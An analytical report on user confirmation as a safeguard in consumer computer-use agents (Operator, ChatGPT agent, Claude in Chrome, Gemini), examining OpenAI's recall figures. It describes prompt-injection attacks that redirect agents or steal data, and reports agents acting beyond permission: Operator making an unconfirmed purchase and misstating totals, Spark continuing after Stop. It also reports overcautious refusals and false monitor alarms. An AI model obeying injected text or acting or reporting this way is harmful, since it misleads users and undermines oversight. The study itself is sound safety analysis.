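# User confirmation as a safeguard in consumer computer-use agents

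## How a computer-use agent asks its user, and what must go right for that to help

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by reading a screen or web page and clicking, typing and scrolling. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google (the maker of Gemini) offer these agents to the public, who use them to shop, book travel, fill in forms and clear out their email. Agents make mistakes, and a hostile website can trick them. All three companies name the user as one of the safeguards, and say the agent should stop and ask, or hand back control, before a step with consequences.

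OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which introduced the model behind the company's first agent, Operator, describes an agent that works in a loop. Software takes a screenshot and passes it to the model, the model works out the next step from that screenshot and the earlier ones, and the software performs the click or types the text. Then it takes another screenshot. The loop continues until the model stops returning actions, according to OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*. In the simplest version of this design, the agent asks the user a question only if the model produces one in place of an action, and nothing outside the model forces it to do so.

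OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report released with Operator, uses buying a pair of shoes as its example. A user might ask for black running shoes, size 9, under $100, delivered to their home. The agent searches, compares a few shops, adds a pair in that size to the cart, signs in, enters the address and places the order. This may take dozens of clicks, nearly all of them harmless. OpenAI graded such actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. A clumsy search does no harm, but ordering the wrong shoes could lose the user money or at least mean having to return them, so the company's policy requires the user's confirmation to complete the purchase.

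### Where the user comes in

The user's first chance to intervene is plan approval, a single approval that covers a whole series of actions before the agent starts. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the help page for Chrome's agent, tells users to review a plan and then press "Start Task". Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome, has a similar step in its older side panel, where the plan lists the websites Claude will use and the approach it will follow. For the shoe purchase, the plan might be to search three shops, compare prices and fill a cart. The user would approve it before knowing which pair the agent will choose, who sells it or what it costs.

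Site permission is a user's advance decision about which websites the agent may read or act on. The agent asks for it before its first action on the shop's site. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* gives three options: allow this one action, always allow actions on this site, or decline. Even if the user chooses "always allow", Claude asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorization.

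At the shop's sign-in page, the order may need a takeover, in which the user personally performs a step such as entering a password or paying. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) says that Operator neither collects nor screenshots what the user enters during a takeover. So a takeover keeps that information private as well as returning the decision to the user. The user also sees the shop's own page and doesn't have to rely on the agent's description of it.

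User confirmation is a pause in which the agent states an action it is about to take and waits for the user to approve or refuse it. In the shoe example, the agent should pause just before placing the order and state the quantity, price and delivery address. Companies handle this step differently. OpenAI intended Operator to ask for approval before submitting an order. According to Google's help page, the agent may ask the user to take over and complete the payment. Anthropic's guide prohibits Claude from making purchases, so the user must place the order.

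Watch mode is OpenAI's rule that the agent stops on sensitive sites when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. A shoe shop would probably not trigger it, but if the shop emails a one-time code and the agent opens the user's mailbox to fetch it, the user has to stay and watch. The rule detects absence, which is easier than detecting inattention, so a user can keep the page open without paying attention to it.

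*DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask before acting, separates asking for permission from requesting a missing fact. Only a request for permission is a confirmation. "Wide fit or standard?" is a request for a fact that the agent needs to do the job. "Shall I place this order?" is a request for permission, and because the agent could go on without it, a missing confirmation is easy to overlook.

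### Three dangers, and the one the user cannot catch

OpenAI's system card for Operator sorts the risks by who or what is "misaligned": the model, the website or the user.

The agent can simply make a mistake. Google warns on its help page that Gemini may click the wrong button, put the wrong quantity in a cart or complete a purchase without permission. In the shoe order, the agent might choose size 6 by mistake. Confirmation is best suited to this kind of error, because the user knows what she asked for and can compare it with what the agent proposes.

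Instructions hidden in a page, email or file can also make the agent serve someone other than its user, which is called prompt injection. For example, a customer review under the shoes might include an instruction for any AI agent to change the delivery address. The user may never see that text, but the agent reads it with the rest of the page. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes an apartment listing that makes the agent recommend it regardless of the user's criteria, and a more serious case in which an email leads the agent to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker.

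The companies count confirmation as a defence here too. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) presents Chrome's confirmations as guardrails against "both model mistakes and adversarial input". OpenAI's system card for o3 Operator, a later version of Operator, lists confirmations and watch mode as measures against both. The original Operator card made a weaker claim about attackers, calling these measures "speed bumps".

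Confirmation helps only against mistakes and injections, not against a user who wants something harmful. One example in the Operator card is a request to order chemicals, including a regulated substance, for delivery to a home address. Asking this user to confirm achieves nothing, because the user wants the chemicals, so OpenAI responds to misuse with refusals, blocked websites and automated moderation. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of misuse of agents on real phones, makes the same distinction, treating misuse as a question of whether the agent should refuse the goal its own user has set.

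### What a confirmation depends on

Security researchers studied a similar problem long before these agents existed. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor described how a security warning can fail: people may not notice it, look at it long enough, understand it, or know what to do about it. Her first advice to designers was to keep people out of the loop wherever possible. An agent's confirmation can fail in all of these ways and in some new ones, because the software must decide when to ask and write a new message each time. For a confirmation to help, six things must go right.

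The agent must recognise when an action needs approval, and one approach is to sort actions by category. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a research system built around human oversight, asks a model whether each proposed action is irreversible or potentially harmful. The model is instructed to require approval for purchases, sending emails and submitting forms, to let ordinary searches through, and to ask when in doubt. According to Parker, Chrome leaves part of the decision to a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, that always trigger a confirmation. However, the boundaries between categories are not always clear. Three computer-science students labelled the 156 scenarios in *DelegationBench*, and the majority said "act" in 69 and "ask" in 71. *DelegationBench* treats these labels only as an informed reference point.

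An agent that decides when to ask by category at least doesn't have to notice that something is wrong with a particular order, which agents seem to do poorly. *SEAM* (2026) replayed real agent runs up to the final review page and then asked the agent whether to submit or stop. When the warning fact was on the review page itself, agents answered "stop" in 29 to 45% of the harmful tasks, and harmful submissions fell by 17 to 27 percentage points. When they had read the fact several steps earlier, in the email containing the request, they answered "stop" in only 2 to 14%, and the question changed almost nothing. No user was involved, so these numbers don't measure how often agents ask people for approval. But they do suggest that an agent that relies on noticing a problem will often reach the submit button without noticing one.

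The agent must also ask before the action takes effect. OpenAI's developer guide says to ask immediately before the risky step and no earlier, and it counts typing sensitive data into a form as transmitting it. By that standard, asking about the home address when the form is complete, just before "Submit", is too late. Asking too early is also a problem, as with the plan for the shoes, which the user approves before there is a price to look at.

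Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied timing for a different reason. An early error can ruin every later step, so a user who checks only at the end may have to start again. They borrowed from reliability engineering, which deals with problems such as how often to inspect a railway track, to compute the checkpoints that minimise total expected time. In a test with 48 people, intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. This is decent evidence that a few well-timed questions need not be a nuisance. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the checkpoint that saves the most time may not be the one just before the payment.

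Next, the request must describe the action truthfully and fully. Under OpenAI's guide, it should state the action, the risk and how the agent will apply the data or change; for sensitive data, it should state what will be shared, with whom and why. The company's own early examples fell short of this. In one of the two sample confirmations in the Operator card, the agent says it has selected all the emails under a label and is about to delete them, then asks whether to proceed. It doesn't say how many emails there are or whether the user could recover them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested approval screens with different amounts of information on 80 volunteers. The barest version left out the action's details, the relevant policy, the history and the consequences. The fullest linked earlier steps to their cumulative result. The history matters because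 steps that are acceptable individually can add up to an unacceptable result. For example, a user who approves one pair of shoes for $90 may not realise that the agent placed the same order ten minutes ago.

The request is harder to keep truthful during an attack. If the model that writes it has also read the poisoned review, the attacker may have influenced the request too. In Cranor's framework, this falls under "interference", which includes attackers who block or fake a security message.

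The user must then read the request. She may well be doing something else, since people use agents largely so that they don't have to watch. Cranor also lists habituation, in which people pay less attention to a request or warning they have seen many times. Studies of people who approve actions, discussed later, bear on how strong this effect is.

Reading the request helps only if the user can tell whether the proposed action is right. She can do this for the shoes, because she knows her size, budget and address better than any software does. This kind of private context is one of Cranor's reasons for keeping people involved at all. But a lay user, meaning a member of the public with no training in security or in supervising automated systems, is much less able to judge technical questions, such as whether to grant an authorization or whether a web address has personal data embedded in it.

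Finally, a refusal must stop the action. Gemini Spark, a Google agent that can work through the user's Chrome browser, shows how this can go wrong. According to Google's help page, when the user presses Stop in the browser's side panel, Spark may try to continue the task, possibly in a separate remote browser or with another tool. To cancel the task completely, the user has to press a different Stop, in Spark's own text box. Refusing a confirmation isn't the same as stopping a task, but it can fail in a similar way, because an agent that is refused one click may still pursue the same goal by other means.

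### A simple model

A short formula captures most of this:

harm remaining per task = e × (1 − r × d)

Here e is the number of harmful errors the agent would commit per task if nobody checked. Confirmation recall, r, is the share of cases needing confirmation in which the agent asks, which depends on recognising the action and asking in time. The chance that a user who is asked stops a harmful action is d, which depends on everything after that, from the wording of the request to the effect of a refusal. The formula counts a wrong shoe size and an emptied bank account equally unless e takes severity into account.

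In a hypothetical example, an agent would commit 5 harmful errors in 100 tasks, asks in 90% of the cases where it should (r = 0.9), and has a user who stops half of the harmful actions it asks her about (d = 0.5). Then r × d is 0.45, and 2.75 errors per 100 tasks still go through. Raising r to 1 would only reduce that to 2.5, while raising d to 0.9 would reduce it to 0.95. The share of errors stopped can never exceed the smaller of r and d, so improving the larger one gains little. A company can estimate r on test tasks without human participants, but measuring d requires people, ideally with their own money at stake.

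The formula holds only if all harmful errors fall on actions that should be confirmed. Many will, but an injection could also make the agent favour one seller's overpriced shoes while it compares products. No sensible policy would have the agent ask for confirmation at that stage, and the order would look fine at checkout. If only a share c of the harmful errors falls on actions that should be confirmed, the remaining harm is e × (1 − c × r × d).

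It also assumes that r and d are independent. If someone measured both on the same harmful errors in real use, multiplying them would be correct by definition. In practice, r is likely to come from a company's test set and d from a study of different people and requests, so the product is accurate only if r and d are independent, which is doubtful. An agent that asks about everything will have excellent recall, but its user may well stop reading the questions. A prompt injection can lower both r and d, because the hidden text that causes the harmful action can also instruct the agent to skip the question or to describe the action as something innocent. Both would then be lowest on the tasks where someone is trying to do harm.

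## October 2024 to January 2025: the first products and OpenAI's first measurements

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic became the first of the three companies to release a computer-use agent. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced a public beta for developers through Anthropic's API, which lets other companies' software send requests to Claude. Anthropic called the feature "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and encouraged developers to start with low-risk tasks. Neither the announcement nor the accompanying research post, *Developing a computer use model*, mentions asking a human to confirm anything, though the post warns about prompt injection and refers developers to further guidance.

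Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use (beta)*, suggests four precautions: run the agent on an isolated virtual machine, keep sensitive data such as login details away from it, restrict which websites it can reach, and ask a human to confirm certain steps. Those steps include any decision with "meaningful real-world consequences" and anything that requires affirmative consent, such as accepting cookies, making a financial transaction or agreeing to terms of service.

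An agent might ask the user for confirmation because an action has consequences or because it requires consent. Asking before a payment can catch a mistake. Accepting cookies is rarely a mistake worth catching, but the website's operator wants a person's agreement, and it isn't obvious that an agent can give it. If a developer followed the advice literally, the agent would also ask the user a lot of questions, since so many websites have cookie banners.

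Anthropic wrote "a human" here, not "the user". In a product built on Claude, that human could be the customer or an employee of the company running the product. Anthropic separately asks developers to inform end users of the risks and get their consent before switching the feature on. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, a technical report on the same model, also doesn't specify who should do the checking, and recommends "keeping a human in the loop for sensitive tasks". Anthropic presented all of this as advice, telling developers to "consider" the precautions.

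The design gave developers an obvious place to put a confirmation. As with OpenAI's agent, the model only proposes a click and separate software performs it. Here the developer controls that software and could make it hold any action until someone approves it. However, a request to click at a pair of coordinates looks much the same whether the button there is labelled "Next" or "Place order". The developer still needs a way to tell which clicks need approval, and the documentation doesn't supply one.

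Even if a developer carefully built in confirmation requests, they would not prevent some errors. While Anthropic's staff were recording demonstrations for the launch, Claude accidentally clicked to stop a long-running screen recording, and they lost all the footage. An agent can ask for confirmation only when it identifies an action beforehand, and Claude presumably did not identify that its click would stop the recording. Such errors were probably common at the time. On OSWorld, a standard test of computer tasks, the model completed 14.9% of tasks, or 22% when allowed more steps, while people completed about 72%.

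A 2026 version of Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation still tells developers to ask a human to confirm the same kinds of step, in nearly the same words.

### Google's prototype

In December 2024, Google announced Project Mariner, an experimental agent that ran as a Chrome extension. Hassabis (2024), in *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, told general readers that Mariner "asks users for final confirmation before taking certain sensitive actions, like purchasing something". Only a group of "trusted testers" could use Mariner at the time, so the text is best read as a statement of intent addressed to future consumers. In the same announcement, Pichai wrote more broadly of agents that act on people's behalf "with your supervision".

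Mariner's second restriction, which may have mattered more, was that it could type, scroll and click only in the browser's active tab. This let users supervise the agent without depending on it to recognise a risky step, but it also made the agent much less convenient. In Google's demonstration, the agent took close to 12 minutes to find contact information for four outdoor companies, according to Engadget's *Jarvis, Google's web-browsing AI, is now officially known as Project Mariner*. Few people would want to supervise a search for that long when they might as well do it themselves.

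Google later in effect dropped the active-tab restriction. When it opened Mariner to US subscribers of its AI Ultra plan, 9to5Google reported that the new version could work on up to ten tasks at a time, which can't all be in the active tab. The confirmation before purchases remained, and users now depended on it more. They could also replay the agent's steps during or after a task, according to Google's *How to use Project Mariner*, although a replay after a mistaken purchase can only reveal it.

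Google published no measurements of Mariner's safeguards at launch. The *Mariner* entry in the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue, lists the prototype's guardrails as "Unknown" and records no safety evaluations by the developer. "Unknown" slightly understates what Google had disclosed, since the company had named two safeguards, but it hadn't said which actions other than purchases counted as sensitive, or how reliably Mariner asked for confirmation.

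### Operator's rules

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 to US subscribers of ChatGPT Pro, a $200-a-month plan. Of the three agents, it was the first that ordinary people could use without technical work or an invitation. Willison (2025), a software developer who reviewed Operator on launch day, noted that Anthropic's version had required people to run a software container on their own hardware, while OpenAI ran the browser on its own servers and let subscribers reach it through a website.

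In its launch post, OpenAI told consumers that its safeguards would ensure that users are "firmly in control". According to a companion research post, OpenAI trained the model to ask for confirmation before finalising a task with outside effects, so that the user can "double-check the model's work before it becomes permanent".

OpenAI separated tasks from actions to decide when Operator should involve the user. A task is the user's goal, such as buying shoes, and an action is a step towards it, such as completing the checkout. The company graded tasks and actions by harm and reversibility. Buying shoes is an acceptable task that contains one risky action, so Operator should do the task but ask the user to confirm that action. OpenAI considered buying shares too risky as a task, so Operator should refuse it from the start.

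This produced four kinds of treatment, which OpenAI describes across the launch post and the system card:

| Treatment | What it covered | Published measurement |
|---|---|---|
| User confirmation | Placing an order, sending an email, deleting a calendar event | Asked in 92% of cases that needed it |
| Takeover | Logins, payment details, CAPTCHAs (puzzles that tell people from software) | None |
| Watch mode | Particularly sensitive sites, such as email and financial services | None |
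| Refusal | Banking transactions, trading stocks, high-stakes decisions such as one on a job application | Refused 94% of a test set |

The treatments can apply one after another in a single task. Willison noted that in OpenAI's launch demonstration, Operator frequently asked for confirmation, and then the presenters took control to enter their credit card details.

A more detailed version of the confirmation rule became public three days later. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, obtained a copy of Operator's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's request, and Willison published extracts. The prompt requires final confirmation before the last step of any task with external side effects, including purchases, deletions, data edits, appointments, messages and file moves. It prohibits asking for confirmation before adding items to a cart or taking "other intermediate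 steps". This is a sensible way to limit the number of questions, as long as the harm comes at the last step.

The system prompt also shows how heavily confirmation depended on the model. OpenAI had trained the model to ask the user for confirmation, then instructed it to do so in the prompt. Operator likewise left CAPTCHAs to the user because OpenAI had instructed it to in the prompt.

Watch mode is an exception, since it pauses the agent automatically. If the user leaves a Gmail page, for example, a warning appears that the site handles sensitive data and that she must monitor it for the task to resume. The warning has two buttons, "Keep paused" and "Monitor task", and by pressing the second she in effect promises to pay attention.

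Operator could take many steps to complete a task. Sherwood News counted 146 in one of OpenAI's published demonstrations, in which Operator worked out the refund on a cancelled online order, and 152 in another, in which it took a grammar quiz. The launch post also encouraged people to run several tasks at once, such as ordering a mug on one site while booking a campsite on another. So on ordinary shopping sites, OpenAI didn't expect users to follow along, but to come back when Operator had a question.

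### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI first estimated how often the agent would go wrong without safeguards. It ran the unmitigated model on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management, and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Someone could reverse 8 of these within a few minutes. The other 5 were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

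- an email sent to the wrong recipient
- labels wrongly removed from emails in bulk, which happened twice
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
- the wrong item in a food delivery order

Five errors in 100 prompts is a small sample. If each prompt is an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 11 errors per 100, so the true rate could be less than half or more than twice the reported one. The list of errors is still useful because all five are of a kind that users should be good at catching. Like a wrong shoe size, they involve things the user already knows.

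To catch a mistake, a user needs to see the relevant detail. "I've set your reminder, shall I save it?" wouldn't help with a wrong date. Of OpenAI's two published examples of confirmations, one includes the address Operator is about to email, so a user could catch a wrong recipient. The other, for deleting everything under a label, doesn't include the number of emails. OpenAI's description of the accompanying screenshot mentions that two are selected, so a user could learn this from the browser but not from the message.

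The second measurement is confirmation recall, the share of cases needing confirmation in which the model asked for it. On 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, the model with safeguards averaged 92%. OpenAI concluded that checking with the user this often "significantly reduces the risk of harm from model mistakes". It also wrote that asking ensures the user has a chance to intervene before a mistake takes effect. That claim is too strong, because the model failed to ask in an average of 8% of the cases that needed confirmation.

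The average could also hide large differences between categories, because OpenAI didn't publish recall for each one. If 92% is the mean of 20 category scores, the agent could have scored about 97% in 19 categories and never asked for confirmation in the other. There is no sign that this happened, but failing to ask before making bulk changes to a mailbox would matter more than failing to ask before booking a restaurant, and a single average doesn't separate the two.

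For tasks that Operator should refuse outright, such as banking transactions, recall was 94% on a synthetically generated test set. A confirmation or watch mode could still have prevented harm in some of the remaining 6%, but OpenAI didn't report how often they would have.

### How good the user would have to be

OpenAI says in the card that it aimed to reduce the impact of model mistakes "primarily through confirmations, which reduced the risk by approximately 90%". OpenAI doesn't explain how it arrived at this number.

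The formula e × (1 − r × d) gives a rough check. With the 5 serious errors in 100 prompts as e and the 92% recall as r, the only unknown is d, the chance that a user who is asked stops a harmful action:

| Share of harmful actions the user stops when asked (d) | Serious errors remaining per 100 tasks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 | 92% |
| 98% | 0.5 | 90% |
| 50% | 2.7 | 46% |
| 20% | 4.1 | 18% |

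On this model, users must catch about 98% of the harmful actions they are asked about for confirmation to reduce serious errors by 90%. That is a lot to expect of someone who has handed over a chore in order to do something else. If users catch half, confirmation prevents slightly less than half of the serious errors, which is still worth having.

A 90% reduction also requires nearly every serious error to involve an action that the agent should confirm. If more than about 2% of serious errors come from other actions, such as accidental clicks, the reduction will be below 90% even if the user catches every error at confirmation.

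OpenAI may have arrived at the 90% by rounding down its 92% recall and counting every question as a mistake prevented. It may instead have run the 100 prompts again with confirmations on and counted the errors that remained. Going from 13 errors to 1 would be a 92% reduction. The 5 serious errors alone can't produce the figure, because stopping four of them would be an 80% reduction and stopping all five would be 100%. The company may also have weighted errors by severity. Under any of these methods, someone had to decide how the user would respond when asked, and the most natural assumption in a test without users is that she responds correctly. If OpenAI assumed this, the 90% is close to an upper limit on what confirmations could achieve with this model.

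The calculation above has weaknesses because the figures come from different task sets. OpenAI found the 5 errors by running a model without safeguards on everyday prompts. It measured the 92% by running a model with safeguards on tasks drawn from its list of risky actions. The 92% is how often the agent asks when an action is risky, which isn't quite the same as how often it asks when it has made a mistake. An agent that has misunderstood what it is doing may also misjudge whether it needs to ask. One that removes labels from hundreds of emails, believing it is tidying up, may not see this as a change that needs approval.

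OpenAI could have tested the assumption about users by showing people a mix of correct and incorrect proposed actions, with Operator's actual confirmation messages, and counting how many of the incorrect ones they refused. The card reports no test with users of any kind. The people who tried Operator before its release were mainly vetted testers looking for ways around its safeguards, which is a different task from deciding whether to approve a routine action such as a grocery order.

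OpenAI described Operator as a research preview, limited the first release to a small group so that it could monitor real use closely, and said it would use what it learned to improve the safeguards. It also blocked some of the tasks where a careless approval would do the most harm, such as moving money between bank accounts. A low value of d does less harm when the worst outcome is a minor mistake, such as a wrong dinner order. But OpenAI presented the 90% in the card as a result, not as something it hoped to confirm later.

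### Questions the user didn't need

OpenAI also did not report how often Operator asks for confirmation when it doesn't need to. Recall does not measure this, because an agent that asked before every click would have 100% recall.

Even an agent that never asked unnecessarily would mostly ask about correct actions. Suppose each of 100 tasks has one step that needs approval, and 5 of those steps are seriously wrong. At 92% recall, the user gets 92 questions, between 4 and 5 of which concern a serious error, so she would be right to say yes about 19 times in 20. Unnecessary questions would further reduce the share that concern serious errors.

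The omission is odd, because OpenAI did report false alarms for two of its other safeguards. On a standard test that includes harmless requests, Operator avoided needless refusals 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. OpenAI said it had tuned the agent to be especially cautious. OpenAI's prompt injection monitor, a separate AI model that checks the screen and pauses the agent if it detects suspicious text, flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens from normal use.

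That is about one screen in 300. A 150-step task involves roughly 150 screens, so if false alarms were spread evenly, a user would face one in about every two tasks of that length. They probably weren't spread evenly, since a page that triggers the monitor once may well trigger it again.

One false alarm became public within days. Willison reproduced a screenshot, shared by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in which Operator was making a meme with the caption "I can assist with any user request". The monitor treated the caption as a possible attack, so Operator stopped and asked the user to confirm that it should follow the instructions on the screen. The options were "Keep paused" and "Mark safe and resume". The right choice was to resume, because the caption was the user's own. After a few false alarms like this, a user could conclude that the warning means nothing.

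At the same time, one early user quoted by Futurism found Operator "simply too slow" and was annoyed that it "didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to". This complaint was probably about the agent getting stuck, not about permission. But an agent can easily have both problems, interrupting the user over a meme and then carrying on when it is lost.

OpenAI's capability tests don't show how much the interruptions hinder users. Operator's model completed 38.1% of the tasks on OSWorld, well above Claude's earlier score. But in a sample prompt OpenAI published from that test, the agent has full authority to act without permission and should not ask for confirmation, because nobody will be watching. If the other OSWorld prompts contained the same instruction, OpenAI measured the 38.1% with an agent that never stops to ask, unlike the one it used to measure the 92%. OpenAI didn't publish a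 figure for how many tasks people finish with Operator as released.

### Speed bumps for attackers

All of these figures concern mistakes made without an attacker's interference. OpenAI considered confirmations, watch mode and refusals only "speed bumps" against prompt injection. It relied mainly on the monitor and on training the model to ignore hostile instructions.

To test the training, OpenAI collected 31 attack scenarios that had worked on earlier versions of the model. Without safeguards, the model was susceptible to 62% of them. Instructions in the prompt reduced this to 47%, and the final model was susceptible to 23%, or about 7 of the 31. OpenAI's staff reviewed these by hand and considered only one truly concerning, which the monitor caught. The monitor also detected 99% of a separate set of 77 attacks from testing sessions.

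These results are encouraging, but they mostly concern attacks that OpenAI already knew about. After testers found new attacks in one session, the company raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day, but until then the monitor had been missing about a fifth of the attacks. Outside the laboratory, a user is likely to be the first to encounter a new attack, and if the model and the monitor both miss it, the confirmation is the only remaining safeguard. OpenAI gave no figure for how often Operator asks for confirmation while it is under attack.

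The card contains one example of what such a request might look like. The user asks Operator to open Gmail and check her email, and the inbox contains a prompt injection. Operator replies that she sent one of the emails and treats the survey linked in it as a task she has given it. It then asks whether it should open the link and fill in the survey.

OpenAI presents this as a mitigated attack, presumably because Operator asked the user instead of simply obeying. That is a real improvement, but the message presents the survey as the user's own request, when she had asked only for her email to be checked. It also doesn't mention that the instruction came from text in the inbox or that it might be an attack. To refuse, she has to remember that she never asked for a survey and trust her memory over the agent's account of what she wanted.

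## February to July 2025: early failures in use and the release of ChatGPT agent

On 7 February 2025, two weeks after its release, Operator spent $31.43 of technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler's money without asking him. Fowler described the purchase in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), and the date comes from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI.

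Fowler had asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator needed him to sign in to the grocery delivery services so it could search them, and he didn't think about the credit cards he had saved there. It found eggs for $5.99 on one site with a $20 minimum order, then moved on to Instacart. Fowler left his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase of a dozen eggs for $13.19, plus $18.24 in fees and tip.

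Operator placed the order without asking for the confirmation that OpenAI's rules required before any purchase, and none of the company's other safeguards stopped it. No takeover was needed for payment details because Instacart already had his card, and watch mode wasn't meant for grocery shops.

OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", and said it had begun to introduce stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations. Ambiguity can't fully explain the failure, because the rule in Operator's system prompt covered every purchase. An agent following it would have asked for confirmation even if it had wrongly inferred that Fowler wanted the eggs.

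"Occasionally" is consistent with OpenAI's test, in which 8% of confirmations were missed. One purchase isn't enough to tell how often this happened to real users, but it shows that the failures weren't limited to trivial actions.

### When the agent misreads the page

Fowler would surely have refused if Operator had asked him to confirm the purchase, because he hadn't wanted to buy anything. Someone who did want eggs might have decided based on the price, but Operator reported the wrong total, $19.68, probably because the checkout screen obscured some of the fees.

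Operator made a similar error when Fowler asked it to find him a cheaper internet plan. It reported one for $13 a month, but the page showed "-$13", meaning $13 less than the $68 he was already paying. Fowler caught the error because $13 seemed too low and he checked the browser window. He might not have noticed a smaller error. Even with no attacker involved, an agent that misreads a page can choose the wrong action and then, because of the same misreading, describe it wrongly to the user.

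A shopping list is harder to check than a single price. In *ChatGPT Agent*, Lee (2025) recalls that in June he gave Operator a picture of a list and asked it to put 16 items in an online cart. It read "Bananas (5)" as "Bananas 15", left out the Cheerios and included several extra items. After he corrected these mistakes, it still put only 13 of the 16 items in the cart. To catch such errors at checkout, a user would have to compare the cart with the list line by line, and a missing item is easier to overlook than a wrong one.

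Prompt injection was also a problem outside the laboratory. In February, as Willison reported, Johann Rehberger showed that it could extract private data from a logged-in account without being stopped by a confirmation.

### A new model for Operator

On 23 May 2025, OpenAI replaced the model behind Operator with one based on o3, which was trained to reason at length before answering. In an addendum to its safety documents, OpenAI reported that confirmation recall had risen from 92% to 94% on the same test, in which the agent now asked for confirmation before every financial transaction.

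This result is encouraging, but OpenAI didn't say how many financial transactions the test contained. The original version had about 30 tasks per category on average. If financial transactions were one category of average size, a perfect score would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%.

The new model was slightly less susceptible to prompt injection, at 20% compared with 23% for its predecessor. OpenAI described confirmations, watch mode and refusals as "base layers" of defence against these attacks, and the separate screen-reading monitor, which hadn't changed, as the primary defence. Needless refusals fell from 30% to 13% on OpenAI's test of harmful tasks, but the company again gave no figure for needless confirmations.

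### ChatGPT agent reaches more people

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. It combined Operator with deep research, a tool that reads many web pages and writes a report. It had a visual browser like Operator's, a text-only browser, a terminal for running code, and connectors that let it read from accounts such as Gmail. It was available on the $20-a-month Plus plan, whereas Operator had launched on a $200-a-month plan.

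OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) told these users "you're always in control", because ChatGPT would request permission before consequential actions and they could interrupt it at any time. OpenAI also conceded in the post that the agent's overall risk was higher, because it had more tools and would reach more people. AARP, an American organisation for older people, repeated the promise about permission to its readers, and also told them the story of the eggs.

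The product also made it easy to leave the agent alone. It could notify users on their phones when it finished, and they could schedule a completed task to repeat. A reviewer for Android Authority left the agent reading car listings while he got a coffee, and it was still reading when he returned about ten minutes later. Leaving an agent alone is sensible when it is only reading, but Fowler had also thought that his agent was only searching.

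*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) argues that ChatGPT agent's users may not anticipate which requests will have real-world consequences, because one chat interface covers everything from answering questions to acting on websites. At launch, users had to select "agent mode" first, which gave them some warning. Fowler's case suggests that such a warning may not be enough, since he knew he was using an agent and still didn't expect "find" to end in a purchase.

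### What OpenAI measured this time

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares the new agent with both versions of Operator:

| Test | Operator (4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for confirmation when it should (confirmation recall) | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Ignored irrelevant instructions in the visual browser | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Resisted theft of data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
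| Resisted theft of data it would have to go and fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 92% | 98% | 89% |

Confirmation recall had barely changed since January. The two Operator models scored lower than the 92% and 94% that OpenAI had published for them in May. The company doesn't explain why, but it may have changed the test. If the July test was about as large as the original, each score has a margin of error of around 2 percentage points, so the differences in the first row are too small to mean much.

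OpenAI adds that 91.0% underestimates the true rate because a large fraction of the recorded failures are "false negatives", presumably cases where the agent behaved correctly but the test marked it as failing. OpenAI doesn't say how large the fraction is. If it were half, true recall would be about 95.5%. The same flaw may well have affected the Operator scores. If so, all three agents were better at asking for confirmation than the table suggests, and the new one still wasn't clearly better than the old ones.

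The results for what OpenAI calls critical actions are more informative. ChatGPT agent asked before 100% of financial transactions, 100% of changes to permissions (for example, on shared documents) and 99.9% of high-stakes communications. Reporting these categories separately partly answers the objection that an average can hide poor results in a dangerous category. If the 99.9% is a simple share of trials, there were at least about 670 trials, so the communications test must have been fairly large or have repeated the same tasks many times. If the test of financial transactions was as large, a perfect score would put the true failure rate below about 0.5%, at least for transactions like those tested.

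This strong result makes another unapproved grocery order much less likely. The evidence on privacy is more limited. OpenAI manually tested the agent on eight tasks with a high risk of mistakenly sharing sensitive data. The agent passed all eight, but with so few tests, its failure rate could still be as high as about 31%.

The new agent was also worse than either version of Operator at refusing high-stakes financial tasks. Confirmation only partly compensates for this, because it may help a user catch a wrong amount but won't stop a bank transfer she asked for.

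### Asking and resisting can fail together

The data-theft results are the weakest in the table. The agent failed to resist a third of the attacks that required it to fetch private information, while o3 Operator failed to resist a quarter. OpenAI based these tests on scenarios from its red teaming, in which testers deliberately look for weaknesses. An ordinary user wouldn't face attacks like this on most pages, but someone trying to steal data would choose attacks that work.

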